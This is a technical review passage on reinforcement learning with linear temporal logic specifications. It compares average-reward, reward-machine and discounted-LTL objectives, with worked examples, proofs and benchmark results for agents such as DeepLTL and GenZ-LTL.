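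Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to weakly communicating environments, which may also contain states that are transient under every policy, like the hall in the robot's environment. The specification must then be a fairness specification, meaning that a satisfying run still satisfies it after any finite beginning is removed. GF a meets this condition but F a does not. The robot without oil shows why the restriction is needed. It satisfies F d only if it slides on its way out of the hall, so the satisfaction probability is 0.1 under every policy.

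### Resetting the automaton

The product may not be communicating even if the environment is. Kazemi and colleagues give the example FG a ∨ FG ¬a. The agent has to guess which half of the formula will hold, and the automaton has no transitions that let it change the guess later. An agent that guesses wrong can still move around the environment, but it can never earn another reward unless someone restarts the run.

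Kazemi and colleagues solve this by adding a reset action, which returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. This makes the product communicating, because from any product state the agent can travel to the environment's initial state, reset the automaton, and continue to any other reachable product state.

The reward is 1 for each accepting transition, a negative number c for each reset, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is needed because an agent could otherwise collect rewards after a guess, reset when the guess turned out wrong, and repeat this forever without satisfying the formula. The proof of correctness considers deterministic memoryless policies on the product:

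1. **Endless resets do not pay.** If a policy resets with long-run frequency p > 0, its average reward is at most pc + (1 − p). Let p_min be the smallest such frequency. If c is below −1/p_min, the average reward is negative. A policy that never resets earns at least 0, so a best policy resets only finitely often.
2. **The optimum is the same everywhere.** The agent can travel between any two product states, so the highest possible average reward does not depend on where it starts. Under a best policy, every recurrent class where the run can settle must therefore have this same average.
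3. **A positive optimum means certain success.** Each of these classes must contain an accepting transition, so the run makes accepting transitions forever. The part of the run after the last reset satisfies the specification, and by absolute liveness the whole run does too.
4. **An optimum of zero means that success is impossible.** If any policy could succeed with positive probability, the agent could travel to an accepting loop and earn a positive average.

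The loops may accept at very different frequencies, but every policy with a positive optimal average succeeds with probability one.

The result does not extend to policies with unlimited memory. For FG a, an agent could see a for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then for three, and so on. The resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of staying in a forever, but the run does not satisfy the formula.

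The method also replaces one unknown threshold with another, because p_min depends on the transition probabilities. Take the task FG a ∨ GF b. Suppose the agent can always move between a region where a holds, which it slips out of after 1,000 steps on average, and a loop that reaches b every ten steps. Only the loop satisfies the formula. But if the agent returns to the region after every slip, resets the automaton and guesses "a forever" again, it earns a reward at almost every step. Its average reward is then about 1 + c/1000, compared with 0.1 for the loop, so the loop earns more only if c is below about −900. A designer who does not know how long the agent can stay in the region cannot tell whether a penalty is large enough.

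### Learning in one uninterrupted run

Kazemi and colleagues learn with Differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm that uses no discount factor. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the highest average reward as well as a value for each action in each state. After each step it computes

error = reward − r̄ + (highest value in the next state) − (value of the action just taken)

It then adds α times the error to the action's value and ηα times the error to r̄, where α is the learning rate and η is a positive constant. The values measure how much more or less total reward the agent collects than it would at the average rate.

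In the charging robot example, r̄ is 1/2 on the direct loop, and being at the charger is worth half a reward more than being in the corridor. If the robot chooses "wander" once and then returns to "direct", it wastes 3/4 of a step on average and loses 3/8 of a reward. In the two-factor scheme with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the same detour loses less than a thousandth of the reward for one visit. Average reward therefore makes it much easier to see that wandering wastes time.

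Without a discount there is no contraction, so convergence depends on other conditions. The product must be communicating, and the equation for the values must have a unique solution up to a constant added to every value. The usual Q-learning conditions on learning rates and exploration also apply, and the agent must not update some actions far more often than others.

Because the product is communicating, the agent can learn from a single uninterrupted run. The discounted methods usually learn in episodes, with resets that return the agent to a good starting state after a mistake. Resetting may be impossible for a real machine, such as a plant that operates continuously.

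### The comparison with discounted methods

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with Q-learning on ten benchmark problems, whose products had 29 to 15,426 states. They ran Q-learning under two reward schemes, one from Hahn and colleagues that rewards reaching a target and one from Bozkurt and colleagues that uses two discount factors.

In the first test, no method could restart the environment. Each method trained on each problem with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. On many problems, every policy the discounted methods learned had a satisfaction probability of 0. The average-reward method had at least some combinations on every problem that produced a policy with satisfaction probability 1, though many of its other runs failed.

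This is good evidence that the complete method works without restarts, but it does not show that average reward is better than discounting. Only the average-reward method had the reset action, and without it a discounted learner can get stuck after one wrong guess by the automaton. A fairer test would give the discounted learners the same action and penalty.

In the second test, the discounted methods learned in episodes, while the average-reward method still learned in a single run. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all the settings by hand and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. The table gives training times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for half of the problems.

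| Problem | Product states | Average reward | Reward at the target | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was the fastest on three of the ten problems and the slowest on three. It was slowest on the two largest products, taking about five times as long as the two-factor scheme on "doublegrid". A penalty of −1 was enough on eight problems, but the penalty for "adverse" was −150.

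All of these experiments store a separate value for every state and action. Kazemi and colleagues cite arguments that discounting is unsuitable for endless tasks when a neural network estimates the values, but they leave tests with such networks to future work.

The 2026 paper also adds a second objective, such as saving energy, to be maximised among the policies that satisfy the specification. Suppose the task is GF a and the agent earns an outside reward of 1 per step in a state where a does not hold. If it collects this reward k times between visits to a, its average is k/(k + 2). Policies that satisfy the formula can therefore have averages arbitrarily close to 1, but none with finite memory reaches 1 exactly. To learn a near-optimal policy, Kazemi and colleagues add a signal that occurs with a small probability at each step. After the signal, the agent earns less at every step until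 it makes an accepting transition. In all seven case studies, the learned policies satisfied the specification with probability one.

### Why the rewards need memory

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, look for an optimality-preserving translation of any LTL formula into average reward, in any finite environment. A translation is optimality-preserving if every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. The designer knows the states, actions, labels and automaton, but must choose rewards that work for all transition probabilities.

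They first prove that rewards without memory cannot do this in general. Their example is a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. At home, the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it drives home.

1. Any policy that succeeds visits the station once and then stays at home forever. Its average reward is the reward for staying at home.
2. A policy that never leaves home also has this average reward, but it always fails.
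3. If the reward depends only on the current move, no choice of rewards can therefore make success better than failure.

Here the designer could know every transition probability and still have the same problem. The product would solve it, because the automaton counts the visits to the station.

A second example shows that the automaton's memory is not always enough. The agent again chooses between gambling and waiting, but its task is now to see an event infinitely often. A successful gamble leads to a place where the event occurs at every step, while an agent that waits makes a short trip to the event with probability q at each step. As before, the rewards must favour gambling when q is 0. When q is tiny but positive, waiting is certain to succeed, but the average rewards hardly change, so they still favour gambling. Le and colleagues state this for rewards that depend on the current move.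 The argument also works for rewards that depend on the automaton state, because they still don't take into account whether waiting has ever led to the event.

### A reward machine that records what the agent has seen

Le and colleagues begin with the easier case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer can then list good loops in the product. A good loop is a set of product states with one prescribed action in each. An agent that follows these actions never leaves the set, keeps visiting all of its states and satisfies the acceptance condition. If a state belongs to several loops, the reward machine uses the first one listed.

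The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step in a good loop, including the steps between accepting visits. If the agent deviates from the prescribed action, all later rewards are 0. Every run therefore has an average reward of 1 or 0, however often its loop accepts. A and B then have average rewards of 1 and α, which are their satisfaction probabilities.

The loops need a single prescribed action in each state because rewarding the agent for staying in a good region is not enough. Suppose an agent has to keep visiting state 1, and in state 0 it can either move to state 1 or stay. Both states belong to a region where success is possible. If every step in this region earned a reward of 1, an agent that stayed in state 0 forever would earn the maximum average reward even though it failed the task.

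When the transitions are unknown, the machine also records every product transition observed so far and computes the good loops as if these were the only transitions. Rewards stop after a deviation but can start again after the agent discovers a new transition. In the petrol example, the agent earns nothing until it has visited the station, returned home and stayed there for one step. The machine then counts staying at home as a good loop and gives a reward of 1 at each later step, unless the car drives to the station again.

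The machine may at first treat a leaky loop as a good one. The robot on the oily floor can earn 1 at almost every step for about a thousand charges, but with probability one it eventually slides into the danger zone. The machine then records the new transition, the automaton enters its "failed" state and the rewards stop for good, so the average over the infinite run is 0. If a run does earn 1 forever, then with probability one the machine has recorded every transition that the loop's actions can cause, so the loop is closed.

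A policy's average reward under this machine is never higher than its satisfaction probability, and the maximum average reward equals the maximum satisfaction probability. So a policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the maximum. No fixed-in-advance translation into discounted return can guarantee this.

The result is compatible with the earlier proof about GF b, because that proof covers only machines that read labels and nothing else. Le and colleagues' machine also reads states and actions, and its design depends on which states and actions the environment has.

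The drawback is the size of the machine, which is exponential because it needs a different memory state for every set of transitions it might have seen. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, even the charging robot has 60 conceivable product transitions, which form 2⁶⁰ sets, or more than 10¹⁸. A single run passes through at most 61 of these sets, but a learner that stores a separate value for each memory state could not easily share experience between runs that discover the transitions in different orders. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

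### Learning through rising discount factors

Differential Q-learning has no convergence guarantee with this machine, because the product is generally not communicating. After a second visit to the petrol station, for example, the car can never return to a state in which it has made exactly one visit. Le and colleagues therefore solve the average-reward problem through a series of discounted ones. In round k, they call an algorithm for discounted return with

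- a discount factor of 1 − 1/k,
- an allowed error of 1/k in the return, and
- a failure probability of at most 1/k².

The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. The product with the reward machine has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap between the best average reward and the next best. Once the discount factor is high enough and the allowed error small enough, every successful round returns a policy with the best average reward. Therefore, from some round onwards, every policy returned is optimal for the LTL formula.

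Earlier, raising the discount factor did not fix the frequency error, because more frequent visits earned more reward. Here the rewards are correct under the average criterion, and discounting is only a way to compute the answer.

However, the schedule is slow. The discount factor reaches 0.99999 only in round 100,000. In the earlier example where a late route needs 20 heads in a row, γ must be within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of one, which takes about 20 million rounds. Le and colleagues report no experiments. They suggest keeping the estimated transition probabilities between rounds to avoid relearning them each time.

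Convergence in the limit is compatible with the impossibility of PAC guarantees for general LTL tasks, because the number of rounds needed may depend on the unknown transition probabilities. This number is finite for each environment, but no single bound covers all environments of a given size.

Palasamudram and colleagues criticise this approach because the discount factors have no direct connection to the environment, so one cannot tell from them when good policies will appear. They also say that it guarantees only that the satisfaction probability converges, which understates the result, since Le and colleagues prove that the policies themselves are optimal from some round onwards. However, Le and colleagues do not express that round in terms of the environment's transition probabilities.

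In stage k of their algorithm for reachability, Palasamudram and colleagues assume that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and they aim for an error and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ each. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. Once the allowed error is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest, every stage produces an optimal policy except for finitely many that fail. This clarifies what determines the learning time, but the user knows neither the smallest probability nor the gap.

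## Keeping the discount and changing the objective

The methods so far are designed to maximize satisfaction probability without letting the discount distort that goal. Other researchers keep the discount and argue that satisfaction probability is the wrong goal for many tasks. Calculations below without a named source are original.

One objection is that delay matters. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) give the example of a rule that every request is eventually granted or denied. A system that answers at once and one with very long waits both satisfy this rule, but few designers would call them equally good.

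The other objection is that satisfaction probability depends too heavily on tiny risks. As with the robot's leaky loop, a risk too small to detect can lower the probability from 1 to 0. Littman and colleagues point out that ordinary discounted rewards avoid this problem, because a sufficiently accurate model of the environment always gives a near-optimal policy.

Almost every real machine has some risk of failure. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) tested agents on endless patrol tasks with zones to avoid. In the ZoneEnv environment, Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL agent broke the safety rule in 34% of episodes, and GenZ-LTL broke it in 4%. If these risks recur for as long as the agents run, both have a satisfaction probability of 0. Any user would still prefer GenZ-LTL, and a discounted objective can express that preference.

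### Operators with a random deadline

The temporal operators in the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues expire at random, as mentioned earlier. With λ as the probability that an operator survives a step, they mean:

- F_λ p: p happens before the operator expires.
- G_λ p: p holds until the operator expires.
- p U_λ q: q happens before the operator expires, and p holds until then.

The agent maximises the probability that the formula holds when both the environment and the deadlines are random. To compute this, Littman and colleagues turn the formula into a small MDP with an accepting and a rejecting end state, combine it with the environment, and give a reward of 1 for acceptance. In one of their grids, the agent must reach red without touching blue and then go to green. It walks around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through it to green.

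Suppose an agent in a good state g slips out of it with probability q at each step. The probability V of satisfying G_λ g follows the same formula as the value of the leaky loop, with λ in place of γ_B:

V = (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λq)

| Slip probability q | G g in ordinary LTL | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.010 |

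An error in the estimate of q changes V by at most λ/(1 − λ) times the error, or 9 times at λ = 0.9. (Littman and colleagues give a looser bound.) At λ = 0.99999 the factor is about 100,000, so V has most of the sensitivity of ordinary LTL.

Under the construction of Littman and colleagues, a run can satisfy the nested formula G_λ F_λ g without ever reaching g, because the formula succeeds if the outer operator expires while a visit to g is still pending. With λ = 0.99 for both operators, a run that never reaches g satisfies the formula with probability 0.497. Making the outer operator last 100 times longer on average lowers this probability to about 0.01.

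### Truth values between 0 and 1

Almagor and colleagues have no random deadlines. Their formulas have a truth value between 0 and 1, which falls as fulfilment comes later. The designer can choose any discounting function that decreases strictly towards 0, such as λⁿ or 1/(n + 1). "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. With exponential discounting,

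- F_λ p has the value λⁿ, where n is the first step at which p holds, and 0 if p never holds;
- G_λ p has the value 1 − λⁿ, where n is the first step at which p fails, and 1 if p never fails.

For these two formulas, the truth value equals the probability of success against a random deadline, so the table above also gives the expected truth value of G_λ g.

Almagor and colleagues designed the logic for verification, which checks whether even the worst run of a system scores above some threshold. With exponential discounting, this problem is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. The logic also keeps the ordinary LTL operators, so a designer can discount only part of a formula.

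For the charging robot, GF_λ c ∧ G ¬d requires prompt charging and absolute avoidance of the danger zone. Because the outer G has no discount, the longest wait for a charge determines the value of a safe run. With λ = 0.99, the direct policy scores 0.99 on the 90% of runs that get through the doorway, so it averages 0.891. The wandering policy scores 0, because an infinite run will include waits longer than any given limit. With oil on the floor, the direct policy also scores 0, however rare the slides are, because the undiscounted operators are still sensitive to tiny risks.

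### Which versions an agent can learn

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, apply the logic to environments with unknown transition probabilities. They discount every temporal operator exponentially, including "next". Their results depend on whether all the operators share one discount factor:

| Specification | Memory that an optimal policy may need | Algorithm for a known environment | PAC learning |
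|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL | Finite | Exists | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL, different factors | Infinite | Open problem in 2023 | Possible |
| Discounted LTL, one shared factor | Finite | Exists | Possible |

PAC learning is possible because events far in the future hardly affect the truth value. If λ is the largest factor in the formula, events after step T change the value by at most ε when T is at least log ε/log λ. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. The learner can therefore treat the task as an episode of T steps if it remembers every label it has seen. Even a single label gives 2⁴⁵⁹ possible sequences of that length. The theorem guarantees that a finite amount of data is enough, but that amount may be impractically large.

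Alur and colleagues use the formula F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂, with λ₁ smaller than λ₂, to show that different discount factors can require infinite memory. The agent waits for a random number of steps k₀, then spends k₁ steps of its choice in a state labelled p₁, and finally moves to p₂ for good. Staying longer in p₁ raises the value of the first half of the formula and lowers that of the second. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best k₁ is about 127 after a wait of 10 steps and 475 after a wait of 50. The best k₁ keeps growing with k₀, so the agent needs a counter with no upper limit.

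If every discounted operator in a formula uses the same factor λ, a finite reward machine can produce rewards whose discounted return equals the formula's truth value on every run. For F_λ p, the machine gives 0 until p holds and 1 − λ at every step from then on, so if p first holds at step n, the return is λⁿ. To negate a formula, it replaces each reward r with (1 − λ) − r. For "or", it runs the machines for both halves and tracks the difference between their totals. After k steps, the remaining rewards of either machine can add up to at most about λᵏ, so once the difference exceeds that, the machine can drop the half that is behind. An ordinary learning algorithm with γ = λ then maximises the specification's truth value.

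### The earlier examples under discounted LTL

If a marks the accepting states, the discounted version of "visit them infinitely often" is G_λ F_λ a. Route C, which makes 20 accepting visits before a trap, has the value 1 − λ²⁰, and route D, which takes 100 steps to reach its accepting loop, has the value λ¹⁰⁰. When λ = γ, these are the ordinary discounted returns multiplied by 1 − γ, so below the same threshold the agent still picks route C, which is correct under the new specification even though it always fails the original one.

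Discounted LTL gives a different result from an ordinary return when the agent chooses between the slow, certain loop A and the fast loop B, which succeeds with probability α. Counting from the first accepting visit, A has the value 1 − λ + λ² and B has the value α. At λ = 0.99, A's value is 0.990, so the agent prefers B only if α is above 0.990, whereas under an ordinary return the threshold is 0.503. A's value tends to 1 as λ approaches 1. Discounted LTL avoids most of the frequency error because truth values don't add up from one visit to the next.

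### Why DeepLTL discounts every step

Jackermeier and Abate keep the ordinary discount for the sake of speed. They point out that their objective matches discounted LTL exactly for F a. It does not match for recurring tasks, because it adds up visits. Their appendix illustrates the resulting error with the choice between A and B.

They train on finite sequences of things to reach and avoid, with a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for a violation. The penalty makes the agent more cautious than their stated objective would. Suppose a risky route takes about as long to fail as to succeed, and a route that is certain to succeed takes 100 steps longer. At γ = 0.998, the agent takes the risky route if its chance of failure is below about 9%. Without the penalty, the limit would be 18%.

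In their untested variant with eventual discounting, the designer must supply a distribution of training formulas, and each step of a training sequence has a flag that marks whether it leads to an accepting state. They prove a multi-task version of Voloshin and colleagues' bound for this objective.

The experiments compare DeepLTL with two earlier agents, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, on 16 finite tasks. The results for one task from ZoneEnv and two from FlatWorld show the range:

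| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach green, then yellow without touching blue, and also magenta (ZoneEnv) | 60%, 424 steps | 85%, 452 steps | 92%, 303 steps |
| Reach orange, then magenta without touching red (FlatWorld) | 63%, 94 steps | 0% | 100%, 53 steps |
| A conditional task with two alternative goals (FlatWorld) | 56%, 49 steps | 64%, 18 steps | 100%, 37 steps |

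DeepLTL was the fastest agent on all eleven tasks in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, and no other agent succeeded more often. On three of the five FlatWorld tasks, another agent needed fewer steps but succeeded less often than DeepLTL. In a ZoneEnv layout designed so that one of two permitted zones was much safer to reach, DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%.

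So the more successful agent was usually also the faster one. These results do not measure how far discounting lowers the satisfaction probability, because all three agents used the same γ in each environment and no experiment changed the objective. The gains come from how DeepLTL represents tasks and plans ahead.

### Objectives in 2026 systems

In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) state that their goal is to maximise satisfaction probability, but their agent maximises rewards for visiting accepting sets, with the same γ at every step. The choice between A and B shows that this reward doesn't in general guarantee the highest satisfaction probability, though they say it does. Their main finite tasks are on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent satisfied the formula in more than 99% of tests. For two endless tasks they report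 the number of accepting visits, which favours faster agents.

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, use no discount in their stated objective. Their agent has a fixed number of steps and receives one reward for the whole run. If the reward is 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of success within the time limit. They also allow the reward to be the number of times the agent completes the task, in which case a faster, riskier policy can again score higher than a safer one. Their training method strengthens this effect by weighting a run with reward R by e^(βR). At β = 1, a policy with an even chance of six completions or none gets more weight on average than one that always completes five.

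*SpecRLBench* lets users define the reward and reports success, safety violations and speed separately. On unfamiliar finite tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 96% of episodes and DeepLTL in 71%. GenZ-LTL also committed fewer violations (1% against 13%) and needed fewer steps (499 against 565). GenZ-LTL, an earlier method by the same group, treats safety as a hard constraint, which Guo and colleagues credit for its low violation rates. The comparison shows that a strict safety rule need not make an agent slow, but it does not isolate the effect of the constraint because the two agents also differ in other ways.

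### When the trade is acceptable

A discounted specification can still rank a fast, risky policy above a slow, certain one. At λ = 0.99, F_λ a favours the early route, which succeeds nine times in ten, over the late route, which always succeeds. Discounting is reasonable for a delivery that loses its value within a few hundred steps, but it expresses "never enter the danger zone" poorly, because a robot that is certain to enter the zone after 500 steps still scores 0.993 under G_λ ¬d.

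Removing the discount from the safety operator does not fully solve this. Suppose the early route's failures lead into the danger zone and the formula is F_λ a ∧ G ¬d. At λ = 0.99 the early route still scores 0.89 and the late route 0.36, because the agent maximises an average and early success makes up for occasional failures. A hard requirement needs its own constraint, or the agent can maximise satisfaction probability first and use speed only to choose among the best policies, much as Kazemi and colleagues do with their second objective.

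For F_λ a, a long enough horizon makes the difference small, because a delay of k steps lowers the value by at most k(1 − λ). At λ = 0.99999, a delay of 100 steps lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points. But the average deadline is then 100,000 steps, so the agent has little reason to hurry, and small risks matter almost as much as in ordinary LTL. A longer horizon also doesn't solve the problem for DeepLTL's stated objective on recurring tasks, where a higher γ does not remove the advantage of more frequent visits.

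It also fails for some discounted formulas. No run can satisfy G p ∧ F ¬p, since p cannot both hold forever and fail at some time. Alur and colleagues show that an agent can still score about 0.5 on the discounted version by keeping p true for a while and then making it false. The best time to switch is after 69 steps at λ = 0.99 and after 693 at λ = 0.999. The best score stays near 0.5 however close λ is to one, even though the probability of satisfying the formula is always 0.

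If the discount is part of the specification, the designer should choose it to reflect how quickly the task loses its value. Jackermeier and Abate list their discounts among the learning algorithm's settings, with the batch size and learning rate. If we treat these discounts as deadlines, the agent has about 17 steps on average in LetterWorld, 50 in FlatWorld and 500 in ZoneEnv. On one FlatWorld task, the trained agent needs 80 steps on average, so it would usually miss the deadline even when it satisfies the formula.
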